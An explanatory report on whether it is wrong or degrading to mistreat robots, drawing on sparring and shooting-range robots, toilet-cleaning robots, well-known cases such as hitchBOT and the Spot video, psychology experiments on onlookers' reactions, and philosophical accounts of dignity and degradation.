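# Is it degrading to mistreat a robot? Punching-bag robots, toilet-cleaning robots and moral concern for machines

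## Robots built to be hit and robots built for dirty work

The ethics of robot mistreatment is a small field in which philosophers ask whether someone who kicks, smashes or humiliates a robot does anything wrong, and psychologists study why so many onlookers feel uneasy at the sight. *Mistreatment* here means treatment that would count as abuse if someone did it to a person or an animal. The term does not imply that treating a robot this way is wrong, which is disputed.

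Engineers build some robots for people to attack. Boxers punch some in training, and soldiers and federal agents shoot at others. Other robots clean toilets, and these raise a different worry. A boxing robot receives what looks like violence, while a toilet-cleaning robot does work that people look down on. Anything wrong with that would have to do with the low status of the job and of whoever ends up doing it (the word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour). Someone could consistently object to the boxing robot and not to the toilet-cleaning one, because many people clean toilets for a living but no employer hires people as live targets.

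### What happens when someone hits the machine

The simplest sparring machines seem not to detect being hit. *Robot Sparring 3.0*, a hobbyist's design, attaches to an ordinary punching bag and uses four servomotors (motors that turn to a set position) to throw jabs and hooks at a difficulty the boxer picks in an app. Its maker mentions no sensor for incoming punches, so the motors presumably keep running when the boxer hits the bag. BotBoxer, which cost $19,900 when a writer for Entrepreneur tried it, has sensors that track the position of the boxer's feet and body. Software predicts where the punch will go, and the bag moves out of the way. *Boxing Training Robot* (Jalamneh and Nabhan, 2023) describes a machine that detects punches and gives feedback on speed, accuracy and form.

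The people who build boxing robots have a decent reason. Elite boxers need to spar, but sparring exposes them to their highest risk of harm, according to *An Intelligent Boxing Robot to Assist in Boxing Training*. The National University of Singapore students behind *BoxBunny*, a robot that responds to the boxer's movements, say that personal trainers are scarce and expensive and that practising with an amateur can end in injury. Any judgement of these robots should take into account that they take punches a human partner would otherwise have to take.

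Humanoid robots have also begun to box. eWeek's *Chinese Humanoid Robot Wins Boxing Match Against Human* (2026) describes a bout at the Chinese company Unitree in which its compact G1 humanoid knocked down a visiting reporter. eWeek says such machines may one day serve as training partners. People already hit the G1 for other purposes. It is the humanoid in the videos used in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), an experiment in which 201 people watched someone mistreat a robot. When a shove tips a legged robot like the G1, sensors in its body and joints detect the tilt, and control software moves a leg to stop the fall. The resulting stagger looks a lot like a person recovering from a blow.

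A bystander might find shooting-range robots harder to watch. The Australian company Marathon makes wheeled robots that carry a plastic human figure. *MCSC demonstrates Robotic Moving Target System* (Hedelt, 2011) describes an early model at a US Marine Corps trial. It had an armoured base, a lifelike mannequin that could take hundreds of shots, and an onboard computer that logged each hit, including where the bullet struck the body, its direction and its speed. After a hit, the mannequin dropped, stayed down for three seconds, reset, and went back to cover. The computers exchange signals, so a hit on one target can make the others drive away as if fleeing.

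Moving robot targets prepare soldiers for enemies who move. The officer in charge of the evaluation remarked that the enemy "very rarely is courteous enough to stand still". The U.S. Army's *Expect the unexpected* reports that soldiers at Fort Carson used to fire at targets that popped up and fell over, whereas moving targets force a squad to decide which threat to deal with first. A Marathon executive told Ebbutt, in *Autonomous robots from Marathon Targets in trials for FPV UAV target training*, that one operator can run dozens of the newer models because they find their own way across the range.

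FedScoop's *Secret Service wants more AI robots for target practice* reports that in 2026 the US Secret Service was planning to spend up to $20 million on more of these robots. The agency's existing ones, from Marathon, reach 11 miles an hour, speak several languages, and stop only after numerous hits or a hit in a vital area. They also make sounds when a bullet strikes, and Marathon advertises that its robots "flinch," "groan" and "shriek". This is a *pain display*, meaning a cry, flinch or facial expression that designers have a robot produce when something strikes it, whether or not it feels anything. Here the display is a sound effect triggered by a hit sensor, and the same hardware could play a different sound.

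Medical schools use pain displays for nearly the opposite purpose. Some patient simulators, mannequins for practising examinations, grimace or cry out when a student presses too hard on a sore spot. A pressure sensor under the artificial skin measures the force, and software selects a matching expression or sound. The student learns to stop or press more gently, whereas a trainee on the shooting range learns to take a cry of pain as the sign of a good shot. Two robots with almost the same electronics could therefore teach their users opposite habits, which is relevant to the concerns about habit discussed later.

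### What happens when the machine gets dirty

Restroom robots are a recent product. Darrow (2017), in *Here Are Jobs We Would Love to Lose to Robots*, wrote that some jobs are so dirty that it is hard to see who would mind losing them to a machine, but the only toilet-cleaning robot Darrow could point to was still on pre-order. Facility managers now have several to choose from. Hytron, described in The Robot Report's *Primech AI to debut Hytron bathroom cleaning robot at CES 2026* (2025), is under 16 inches wide, so it fits into a toilet stall. It cleans bowls, urinals, sinks, mirrors and the floor around them. Its maker says that an onboard Nvidia computer navigates, detects obstacles and replans the route, and that jets of electrolysed water wash the surfaces. The company planned to begin mass production in early 2026. A rival machine, Interclean's *T1* (2026), maps the restroom by itself,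 picks up litter and scrubs with two arms.

These robots vary in how much of the mess they register. According to CleanLink's *Startup Introduces VR Enabled Restroom Cleaning Robot*, staff at the startup Somatic clean a virtual copy of each restroom once, and the robot then works from that demonstration, finding its way with LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A critic interviewed in Paul's *These bathroom-cleaning bots won't replace human janitors any time soon* complained that the company's demonstration video shows only clean bathrooms. The complaint was about performance, but it also bears on how the robot works, since a machine that follows a recorded plan presumably makes much the same passes over a spotless bowl and a foul one. In *Mobile Manipulation Robot for Toilet Cleaning*, Kondhalkar (2026), at the University of Hamburg, tried a more flexible design, a two-armed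 robot that picks up ordinary cleaning utensils. It is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into movements.

A soiled robot needs little more than a wash. The T1 sanitises its tools after every task to avoid carrying germs between surfaces, which protects the people who use the restroom. None of the makers describes a component that would function as disgust, or as embarrassment at being the one who cleans up, both of which a human janitor may have to live with.

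### Three robots that made the news

Most people know the question from a few stories, and the oldest is the least reliable. New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (May 2007) retold a *Washington Post* report about the roboticist Mark Tilden and a robot about five feet long, built like a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them. Each explosion took off a leg, and the robot continued on the remaining legs. When it had only one left, an Army colonel who could not bear the sight ordered Tilden to stop and called the demonstration inhumane.

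The engineering in the story is credible, since Tilden (1995) proposed such machines in *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines* while working at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A controller of 12 transistors, fewer than in a pocket radio, would keep them walking after they lost several limbs. Tilden also wrote that they were not intelligent enough to "understand" that they were in a minefield. New Atlas reported that the test happened "recently", but the incident may well be a decade older than the article. Tilden was already negotiating to clear a US Army testing range in March 1996, when Arthur (1996) interviewed him for *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army*. New Atlas names neither the colonel nor the place, so the story is only an anecdote. Tilden had anticipated the problem, telling Arthur that "You can't have a minesweeping robot that looks cute"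 because people would grow attached to it and refuse to send it out. If the story is true, the colonel was concerned for the robot even though it looked like an insect.

The Spot video is much better documented. In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics, which Google then owned, released footage of employees kicking a four-legged, 160-pound robot hard from the side. The robot skittered and caught its balance, demonstrating its selling feature, that it was hard to knock over. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) found viewers who called the video rude, and one who expected a twinge of guilt despite knowing that the robot was not sentient. The animal-rights group PETA said that it would lose no sleep over the incident, but added that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. The Independent's *Robot dog* described a moment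 when Spot seems to cower, and attributed it to projection combined with the mechanism that keeps the robot upright. Pity was only part of the response to these machines. Moses and Ford (2021), in *See Spot save lives*, analysed social media reactions to the company's quadrupeds and found fascination mixed with suspicion and dark jokes about killer robots.

Later that year somebody destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot with a cylindrical head, foam arms and a raised thumb. Two Canadian researchers had sent it to cross the United States with help from strangers. It could hold a limited conversation, a GPS unit tracked its position, and a camera took a picture about every 20 minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitchhiking robot's cross-country trip in US ends in Philly*. It left Massachusetts on July 17 and got as far as Philadelphia, where it was destroyed in the early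 hours of August 1. Grantland's *Rest in Pieces, HitchBOT* described its white, bucket-shaped body lying on a pile of dead leaves, with the arms torn off and laid at its sides and the head missing. Frauke Zeller, one of the researchers, was surprised at how upset she was.

McMaster University's *hitchBOT creators* (2015) records that the team did not want to press charges or even find the culprit. Their experiment was meant to test whether robots can trust humans, and damage was always a possible result. The university also wrote that the robot's body was on its way back to "its family in Canada". The robot's own sponsors were engaging in *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human.

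Only hitchBOT's attacker damaged someone else's property. Boston Dynamics kicked its own robot, and Tilden blew up his own while the Army watched. Damage to someone else's property therefore can't explain why people objected to those two cases.

### A bicycle, a dog and a robot dog

Suppose a man kicks his neighbour's bicycle and bends a wheel. He has wronged the neighbour, who has to pay for the repair, but not the bicycle. If the neighbour had given him permission, there would be little to object to. If he then kicks the neighbour's dog, there is a further objection, that it hurts the dog. The neighbour's permission would not remove that objection, which would be just as strong if the dog were a stray.

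Philosophers describe the difference by saying that the dog has *moral status*, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and not only for the sake of others. The most familiar basis for moral status is *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else could be a basis for it.

Now he kicks the neighbour's robot dog. A *direct reason* not to kick it would come from the robot's own moral status, as with the real dog. An *indirect reason* comes from something other than the robot's moral status, such as the effects on people or animals, the kicker's character, or what the kick expresses. The neighbour's repair bill is an indirect reason, and it is nearly the only reason not to kick the bicycle.

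Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, a philosophical essay prompted by a young woman who kicked a robot dog in the head on a night out in Brisbane, argues that property cannot explain why it disturbs us to see people abuse robots they own. The essay also rules out, for now, a direct wrong to the robot, because present robots feel nothing. It allows that a kick may upset onlookers but treats this as a weak reason, since some people will be upset by anything. It takes two other reasons more seriously, that kicking robots breeds cruel habits and that the kick expresses a bad attitude here and now, and favours the second. So does the 2026 review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, which holds that until robots become sentient, if they ever do, the ethics of how people treat them depends on what that treatment reveals.

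A direct reason not to kick a robot would still apply in a locked warehouse, with the owner's permission and nobody watching. Most indirect reasons would weaken there, although one about the kicker's character might not. Indirect reasons also depend on details that a designer can change, such as the robot's shape, its sounds and the purpose of the blow.

Anyone judging a particular robot therefore needs to answer several questions. They come in this order because unease alone is not enough for a judgment, and because whether the machine could suffer affects how much the later questions matter.

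1. What are people reacting to when the treatment disturbs them: the damage, the robot's shape, a pain display, or the evident pleasure of the person doing it?
2. Does the treatment *degrade* the robot, that is, treat it as lower than the standing it has, and does a thing without feelings have any standing to lose?
3. Is there a serious chance that this machine has moral status, so that someone could wrong it directly?
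4. Does treating robots this way lead people to treat other people or animals worse?
5. What does the act show about the person who does it, and about their attitude to whatever the robot resembles?
6. If the robot does work that people find demeaning, would it make things better or worse to design a machine that wants such work?
7. Given the answers, should anyone change how people use the robot, or how engineers build it?

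## What people react to when a robot is mistreated

People judging a case like the Spot video usually start from a feeling that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied that feeling for more than a decade, mostly by showing people a robot being attacked and asking how angry, sorry or guilty they feel. The experiments give some idea of whether the feeling is made stronger by worse damage, a more human shape, a cry of pain, or nastier behaviour by the attacker.

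### Damage and shape

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, recruited 201 people online and assigned each of them at random to one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. Afterwards the viewers rated their own anger and guilt and wrote down what they thought. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* has the same average age, the same numbers of men and women and the same anger ratings, so the two papers almost certainly describe one experiment. These were the average ratings:

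| Robot | What people did to it | How human it seemed | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like, six legs | Tore its legs off one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | Laughed at it, kicked it and pushed it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid (Unitree G1) | Taunted it, hit it and shoved it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

The papers do not state how long the anger and guilt scales were, so the differences between robots are more informative than the scores themselves. The difference in anger between the spider and either of the other robots is nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ), which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. The guilt results are less certain. Viewers felt guiltier about the two-legged robot than about the spider. They also reported more guilt about the humanoid than about the spider, but that difference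 misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the paper's table, although the text calls it significant.

Damage does not explain these ratings. The spider made people least angry, even though it lost its legs while the other two mostly stumbled and fell.

The robots' shape might explain the different reactions, and Yang and colleagues conclude that *anthropomorphism* drives the protective response. Their design can't really support that, because the videos differed in more than shape. People laughed at or taunted the two upright robots, and neither paper mentions any laughter in the spider video. Several viewers also thought the leg-breaking was a test of whether the robot could cope with shorter legs, which would give the people in the video a decent excuse. To isolate shape, an experimenter would have to show the same act, with the same laughter and apparent purpose, done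 to all three robots.

A result that holds up better is that finding a robot creepy doesn't seem to stop people from objecting when someone kicks it. Roboticists have long worried about the *uncanny valley*, the idea that a robot gives people the creeps when it looks nearly human but not quite. Viewers found the two-legged robot the eeriest of the three, but they were about as angry on its behalf as on the humanoid's. Software that scored their facial expressions through a webcam detected more anger for the two-legged robot than for either of the others.

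The written comments also changed from one video to another. People who saw the spider mostly discussed whether it could feel and who owned it. "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'," one wrote. Some felt sorry for it anyway, and called their own sympathy irrational. People who saw an upright robot wrote much more about the attackers. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" asked one. Others called the treatment a moral failing, or said that they were ashamed of the human race. (The 2025 paper describes the humanoid as four-legged in places, so its finer distinctions between the two upright robots are best ignored.)

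The researchers also split the viewers in half by how far each put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The kind of robot affected anger about equally in both halves, but they differed in what they wanted done. Among people in the more traditional half who saw an upright robot, roughly 40% supported some form of legal protection, often to keep order or decency. The other half tended to say protection should depend on whether robots ever become sentient.

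### The same kicks for a man and a robot

Corridor Digital, a special-effects company, accidentally found a way to keep the act constant while changing the victim. In 2019 it released a spoof of the Boston Dynamics videos, in which engineers torment a humanoid Atlas robot until it turns on them. An actor in a tracksuit played the robot, and the company's artists then replaced him with a computer-generated Atlas. The unedited footage therefore shows a man receiving exactly the treatment that the robot receives in the finished film.

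Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, cut each version into 16 clips. People insult, kick, taunt or shoot the victim in the first 14, and the victim fights back in the last two. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people, who each saw either the man or the robot and rated every clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7).

Viewers rated the acceptability of the abuse at 2.40 when the victim was a man and 2.53 when it was a robot, a difference small enough to be chance. Both ratings fall between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". Viewers rated the man's retaliation at 3.74 and the robot's at 2.99, although the movements were identical. They saw the robot's blows as more abusive, and that perception accounted for the whole gap. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people give robots a status similar to that of animals, which we may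 not torment but which have no recognised right to hit back.

The first result doesn't establish that people think hitting a robot is as bad as hitting a man, because a study of 127 people could have missed a real difference. Bartneck and Keijsers had excluded 39 participants, mostly for finding the clips unrealistic. When those participants were included, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable than abuse of the man (2.61 against 2.41), though the difference was just short of significance. More importantly, nobody in the experiment compared the two victims. Someone who sees only robot clips may choose "unacceptable" to mean unacceptable as a way of treating a robot. If asked whether to shoot the man or the robot, the same person would presumably choose the robot without hesitation.

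Even so, the viewers clearly disapproved of the robot's treatment, and the researchers consider two explanations. Viewers may have seen the robot as humanlike, or they may have objected to bullying whoever the victim is, which is closer to an idea of the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Bartneck and Keijsers favour the humanlike explanation because, they argue, people who objected only to the behaviour would have rated the man's and the robot's retaliation alike. This argument is weak because the retaliation clips vary the attacker, not the victim as the abuse clips do. A viewer could object to bullying regardless of its victim and also think that a machine should not attack people.

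### Cries of pain

In the best-known early experiments, published in 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people videos of someone tormenting Pleo, a small toy robot dinosaur. The viewers reported pity for the toy and anger at the tormentor. The team's later brain scans found that watching a robot being abused produced some of the same activity as watching a person being abused, though less of it. These studies established that people really have this reaction and don't just report it to be polite, but they didn't establish which feature of the robot causes it.

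Marieke Wieringa's doctoral experiments at Radboud University in the Netherlands come closer to answering that, because only the robot's response changed. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, she and her colleagues asked people to shake a robot violently. The robot sometimes stayed silent and sometimes made pitiful sounds. People had no apparent difficulty shaking the silent robot, but were less willing to shake the whimpering one again. In another test, they could shorten a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Most were happy to do this when the robot was silent, but chose the boring task once it started to whimper.

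The university's account has no sample sizes or percentages, so the size of the effect is unknown. People may also be avoiding the unpleasant sound of whimpering rather than showing concern for the robot, just as they might choose a dull task over listening to a car alarm. However, Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretends to be in distress, and a car alarm doesn't make people feel guilty. Most of her participants wanted robots to respond realistically to mistreatment, as a signal that violence is not OK. Wieringa worries that companies will exploit such displays and wants governments to regulate them.

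People do not always act on the feeling, either. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a "student" increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, and many continued to the end despite the student's protests. Bartneck and other colleagues later repeated the procedure with a robot as the student. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* reports that every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts. A soldier who shoots a shrieking target on a range is also following instructions, so we can infer little about the soldier's feelings from a willingness to shoot.

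### The person doing it

The explanations so far have mostly concerned the robot's shape or sounds. Two further experiments suggest that onlookers are judging the attacker at least as much as they are reacting to the robot.

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), Wieringa, Müller and colleagues gave people a short text about a robot called George and a Dr Richardson, who either regularly oils George's circuits or stabs a scalpel into its sensors. Half of the readers learned that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and half that it had no emotional abilities. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 429 people and then with 677.

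Hardly anyone thought that George could feel pain. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint, no group averaged as much as 3. Ratings were higher when he was described as emotional. In the larger experiment, readers of the stabbing story gave the emotional George an average of 2.73 and the unemotional George 1.57. The stabbing also raised the ratings a little, from 2.14 to 2.73 for the emotional robot and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the unemotional one. Psychologists call this effect of the stabbing the "harm-made mind". When people see a deliberate attack, they look for a victim and become slightly more inclined to think that the target can suffer.

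On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), readers rated the stabbing 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, compared with about 5.1 for the oiling. Whether George could show emotions made no detectable difference to these ratings. People thought the emotional robot was somewhat more capable of pain, but they didn't think stabbing it was significantly worse. If they had condemned the stabbing because they believed George was suffering, they should have condemned it more when they thought the robot more capable of pain.

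Readers' opinion of Richardson changed most. Whether he stabbed or oiled George accounted for 36% and 22% of the variation in how kind and helpful they thought he was (after setting aside what the other factors explained), but only 1% and 2% of the variation in how much pain they thought George could feel. Some of that gap must come from readers approving of the oiling, since the stabbing was compared with looking after the robot. Wieringa and colleagues point out that readers may simply dislike harmful actions of any kind.

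In the first experiment, Richardson attacks George because he envies the robot's creator, so a reader might condemn him for wronging another person. In the second, he is the creator and stabs his own robot because its upkeep bores him. Readers still thought this was wrong, which is hard to explain as concern for someone else's property.

This experiment is in some tension with the shaking ones. People who read that a robot could show fear judged its attacker no more harshly, while people who heard a robot whimper stopped shaking it. Perhaps hearing distress affects people in a way that reading about it doesn't, or perhaps a whimper influences what people are willing to do themselves more than how they judge somebody else. As far as these studies show, nobody has tested the two explanations against each other with the same robot.

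Parents show the clearest interest in the attacker. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) reports an experiment with 332 parents of young children, which Naggita and three colleagues first published in 2022. Each parent watched a video of a 20-year-old actress losing a guessing game against a small humanoid robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and imagined their own child in her place. In some videos she gave up calmly, and in others she cursed at the device, shook it or slammed it down, and stormed out.

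Aggression raised the parents' concern from 3.02 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, and the type of device made no reliable difference. When asked what concerned them, parents most often mentioned the child's lack of patience, lack of emotional control, rudeness or aggression, and bad language. These concerns would apply equally to a child who threw a board game across the room.

The parents also felt some sympathy for the machines, more for the robot (4.04 out of 7) and the speaker (3.73) than for the tablet (3.07). They called the smart speaker mistreated at least as often as the humanoid robot (52% against 42%, a difference that could be chance). They also rated the two about equally humanlike, even though the speaker is a plastic puck with no face or limbs. The researchers suggest that Americans are more used to smart speakers. The exact figures shouldn't be given much weight, because the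 parents imagined a child while watching an adult on a screen, which is quite different from watching a child hit a robot in the living room.

### Why the feeling is poor evidence about the machine

A dog yelps because something hurts, so the yelp is evidence of pain, though imperfect. The shriek of a shooting-range robot is a recording that someone chose. Replacing it with a doorbell sound or silence would change nothing that could bear on whether the robot feels anything, but the shaking experiments suggest that onlookers would feel quite differently about it.

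This is the basis of an argument that our reactions are unreliable evidence of a *direct reason* not to mistreat a robot. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a recorded shriek causes 80% of onlookers to pity the robot, and would do so whether or not the robot felt anything. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the pity doesn't change the odds that the robot is suffering. Someone who began by thinking there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was suffering should still think so after seeing the onlookers' reaction.

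Other experiments give more reason to doubt that the feeling detects pain. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, people rated how much pain humans and robots felt from blasts of noise. They thought machine-like robots felt less pain than humans did, and human-like robots slightly more than humans. Those ratings can't have come from sensitivity to who could actually be hurt. According to *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, people see more of a mind in a robot when someone harms it, and also when they imagine being a person who helps it, even though imagining this does nothing to the robot.

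The argument shows only that pity is not evidence that a robot feels, not that the robot doesn't feel. A lack of pity isn't evidence either. If a robot that can suffer is ever built as a grey box with no loudspeaker, people will probably be content to let someone kick it, but that won't show that it feels nothing. The argument also assumes that the robot's display of distress is separate from whatever else goes on in the machine. If its cries were produced by internal processes that someone had independent grounds to regard as pain, they would be evidence of pain, as the dog's are. Those grounds would have to come from studying how the machine works.

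Some philosophers deny that moral consideration depends only on what a robot is like inside. *Towards a social-relational approach* argues that it also depends on the relations between people and robots, so how a robot appears to us matters morally. This would give moral weight to people's reactions when a robot is mistreated, but it would also mean that a company could increase what people owe its product by giving it a sadder voice.

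### Why it may still be good evidence about the act

Most of the people in these experiments said that the robot had no feelings but that kicking it was still bad. The argument about unreliable displays doesn't affect that opinion, because the opinion is about the person doing the kicking, whose behavior was not prerecorded. The laughter of the people who watched the two-legged robot, for example, was real as far as anyone can tell.

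The robot's appearance is poor evidence about the robot, but it matters when judging the attacker, who can see and hear it too. A man who goes on shaking something that whimpers has to ignore the whimper, get used to it, or enjoy it, unlike a man who shakes a silent box. It can therefore make sense to object more strongly to the first man, even if both are shaking identical electronics. The feeling's sensitivity to shape and sound is useful for judging the attacker's conduct, even though it makes the feeling unreliable for detecting pain.

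That leaves plenty of room for error, chiefly about purpose, because viewers of a 35-second clip have to guess why people are acting as they are. The engineers who kicked Spot were demonstrating its balance, and a viewer who took them for bullies was wrong, however natural the reaction. Bartneck and Keijsers mention that Boston Dynamics has since added a notice to its videos saying that the treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot". This addresses concern for the robot but not concern about the engineers' behaviour, for which a sentence explaining what the kick was testing would have been more useful.

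Readers may also be wrong about character even when they know the purpose. Wieringa and colleagues showed that people think a man who stabs a robot is unkind in general, but they did not observe how such men actually treat others. Whether people who mistreat robots treat others worse, and whether witnesses copy them, are questions that need separate evidence.

A strong reaction to a particular case can still be useful if the person judging it changes one detail at a time and checks whether the feeling remains. They might imagine the robot muted, the same motors in a plain box, or the person kicking it as bored, laughing or taking measurements. If the feeling disappears when the robot is silent, it was largely a response to a recording and is little evidence about the machine. If it remains with the plain box but disappears when the kick turns out to be a safety test, it was about the person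 kicking.

A sparring robot that has no face and makes no sound may provoke little feeling when it is hit, since the boxer is plainly there to train. The shooting-range robots are a harder case, because the trainee has a good purpose but is firing at something designed to scream. The experiments offer almost no guidance on toilet-cleaning robots, since nearly all of them were about harm to a robot and none asked people to watch a machine scrub a urinal. If that sight bothers someone, the reason must be something other than violence or cries of pain, most likely the thought that the work is beneath whoever does it.

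## Whether a thing without feelings can be degraded

An onlooker may call scrubbing urinals degrading even if the janitor doing it is comfortable. To *degrade* something is to treat it as lower than its standing, and feelings aren't part of that definition. So even if neither the sparring robot nor the toilet-cleaning robot feels anything, as this report assumes from here on, it isn't obvious that they can't be degraded.

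Judges have had to decide how far degradation depends on injury or on what the victim feels. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans "inhuman or degrading treatment", and Strasbourg Observers (2015) reports that the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 14 votes to 3 that Belgian police had degraded two people by slapping them in custody, though a slap usually does little physical damage. In an English case that the legal philosopher Waldron (2010) discusses in *Inhuman and Degrading Treatment*, the High Court held that carers can degrade a patient who is unaware of it, if right-thinking bystanders would see the treatment as debasing. Waldron agrees, and adds that even a willing victim can be degraded. His example is dwarf-throwing, a bar entertainment that a French court allowed a town to ban on grounds of dignity.

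The unaware patient is a person, though, and already has the standing that degrading treatment fails to respect. It is much less clear that a robot has any standing. Philosophers and lawyers have based standing on several things, not all of which require feelings.

### Rank

Waldron starts from the dictionary definition of "degrade", which is to reduce someone from a higher rank to a lower one. Treating a queen like an ordinary lady degrades her, and so does treating a professor like a graduate student. In the film *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, Colonel Nicholson accepts that his captors may make private soldiers do manual labour, but he suffers badly for refusing to let them make British officers do it.

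Waldron argues that modern human dignity raises everyone in rank, giving them some of the respect that once belonged to the nobility. On his view, people degrade a man when they treat him as something that ranks below a human adult, such as by herding him like an animal, using him as a mere instrument, treating him like an infant or making him out to be a demon.

Treating a person like a machine is degrading because a machine ranks lower than a person. Punching BotBoxer, a sparring machine that moves out of the way of punches, does not degrade it, because it is already a machine and has no higher rank to lose. The same is true of using the robot Hytron to clean toilet bowls, since it was never used for higher-status work. If a hotel moved a robot from the reception desk to the restrooms, the staff might joke about its demotion, but the move would degrade the robot only if somebody had owed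 it better treatment at reception.

People might, however, be able to give a robot a rank. Waldron describes two ways to understand the high rank of human beings. We may have decided to treat everyone like royalty, or humans may already have that rank because they can reason or because God made them in his image. If a decision is enough to confer rank, an army could honour a bomb-disposal robot with a title and a medal. Throwing the robot into a skip afterwards would degrade it in the dictionary sense, although only the soldiers who had honoured it would have a complaint.

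### Humiliation

The philosopher Avishai Margalit offers a different test in *The Decent Society* (1996). He argues that an institution humiliates someone when it gives them a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured, so the reason matters more than the feeling. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, points out that some people feel humiliated without a sound reason, while others find ways not to feel humiliated by treatment that would justify the feeling.

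A reason to consider one's self-respect injured has to be a reason for somebody, and neither robot has a view of itself that an insult could contradict. BotBoxer tracks the boxer's feet but has no opinion about how it should be treated. A manufacturer could add a loudspeaker that announces "I feel humiliated" after every punch, but that would be a recording, like the shrieks on the shooting range. If a toilet-cleaning robot gives anyone a sound reason to feel humiliated, it is more likely to be a human cleaner whose employer advertises that the work is unfit for people.

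Lukes doubts that Margalit has found a single wrong that all his examples share. One of Margalit's forms of humiliation is treating human beings as beasts or machines, yet surgeons rightly treat a patient's body somewhat like a machine. Lukes also objects that asking for a "sound reason" doesn't settle the dispute, because people disagree about what a gesture symbolises and somebody still has to decide who is right. These are real difficulties for judging how people treat each other, but they don't show that a robot can be degraded, since both sides of any such dispute assume there is a person whose self-respect is at stake. *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* contains a rival approach that explains humiliation in more psychological terms, without relying on a special human dignity, so it applies even less well to a robot, which has no psychology.

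### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguished things that have a price from things that have dignity. An equivalent can replace something with a price, but nothing can replace something with dignity, and for Kant every person has dignity. Using a person merely as a means treats them as though they had only a price.

BotBoxer has a literal price and can be replaced by another BotBoxer, so someone who treats it as a mere thing is not mistaken about what it is. An article in Communications of the ACM presents a similar view of Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, before asking what people might owe to robots. On that view, kicking the robot is okay, though stupid, if you own it and the kick harms nobody and infringes nobody's rights.

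Kant, however, bases dignity on reason rather than feelings, and in particular on the ability to act on moral principles that one recognises for oneself. A machine that felt nothing but could do this might have dignity, and using it as a punching bag might then degrade it without hurting it. Neither robot is close to having this ability. Hytron, for example, can plan a new route around an obstacle, but it can't consider whether it ought to be cleaning toilets.

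A bigger problem for Kant's division is that it seems to leave no room for anything between persons and things. A dead body can't reason or feel, yet hardly anyone treats it as just another object.

### Corpses

*Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons* (Leshem, 2024) begins with Jock Adams, who died of an overdose in Washington, D.C., in 2018. His brother could not afford a burial, so the city paid $485 to cremate him and placed his ashes in a well-known cemetery. A few years earlier, the city would have sent his body to a pet crematorium and put the ashes in an unmarked plot beside heaps of trash. If he had died five miles further north, in Maryland, a state board would probably have passed his body to a medical school for about $140.

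Leshem then asks us to imagine that Adams had also left an old coat. If nobody claimed it, few people would mind the city selling it, giving it away or throwing it out. The body has no more feelings than the coat, so something else must explain why doing the same to the body seems troubling. After surveying American law, Leshem concludes that it places corpses above venerated objects and below living people, somewhere near living animals. If this is right, the law already gives standing to something that can't feel.

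A robot doesn't automatically have the same standing as a corpse, because much depends on why a corpse has it. Leshem distinguishes a realist reading, on which the corpse itself has an interest in dignified treatment, from a fictionalist one, on which the interest belongs to the person who died. On the fictionalist reading, a sparring robot has no such standing, because it was never a person. On the realist reading, it would have that standing only if it shared whatever gives a corpse its interest. Leshem leaves AI models to future research.

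Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, thought of a corpse as a natural symbol of the person. In *The Mistreatment of Dead Bodies* (1985), he took people's feelings about this symbol seriously but warned against letting them override the needs of the living, for instance when a dead person's organs could save someone. *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* goes further and argues that death turns a human being into a mere thing. It suggests that respect for dead bodies may be irrational, but accepts that it is deep-rooted and hard to eradicate.

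The closest parallel to a robot that people hit for a good purpose is a German controversy over crash tests with corpses. Over two decades, researchers at the University of Heidelberg strapped more than 200 corpses, eight of them children's, into cars and crashed them. TIME's *Bodies of Evidence* reported that the researchers bandaged the faces to avoid looking into the eyes of the dead. The engineers said the research would save lives, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Cadavers in Car Safety Research*, while critics wanted them to use dummies.

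A crash-test dummy also has a human shape, goes through the same collision and feels exactly as much as a corpse does. The critics weren't objecting to violence against human-shaped objects, then. They cared that each body had been someone. A sparring robot is like the dummy in this respect, even if a boxer finds it unpleasant to punch a machine with a face. (The bandages may have made the tests easier for the researchers, but it is hard to see how they made the treatment of the dead any more respectful.)

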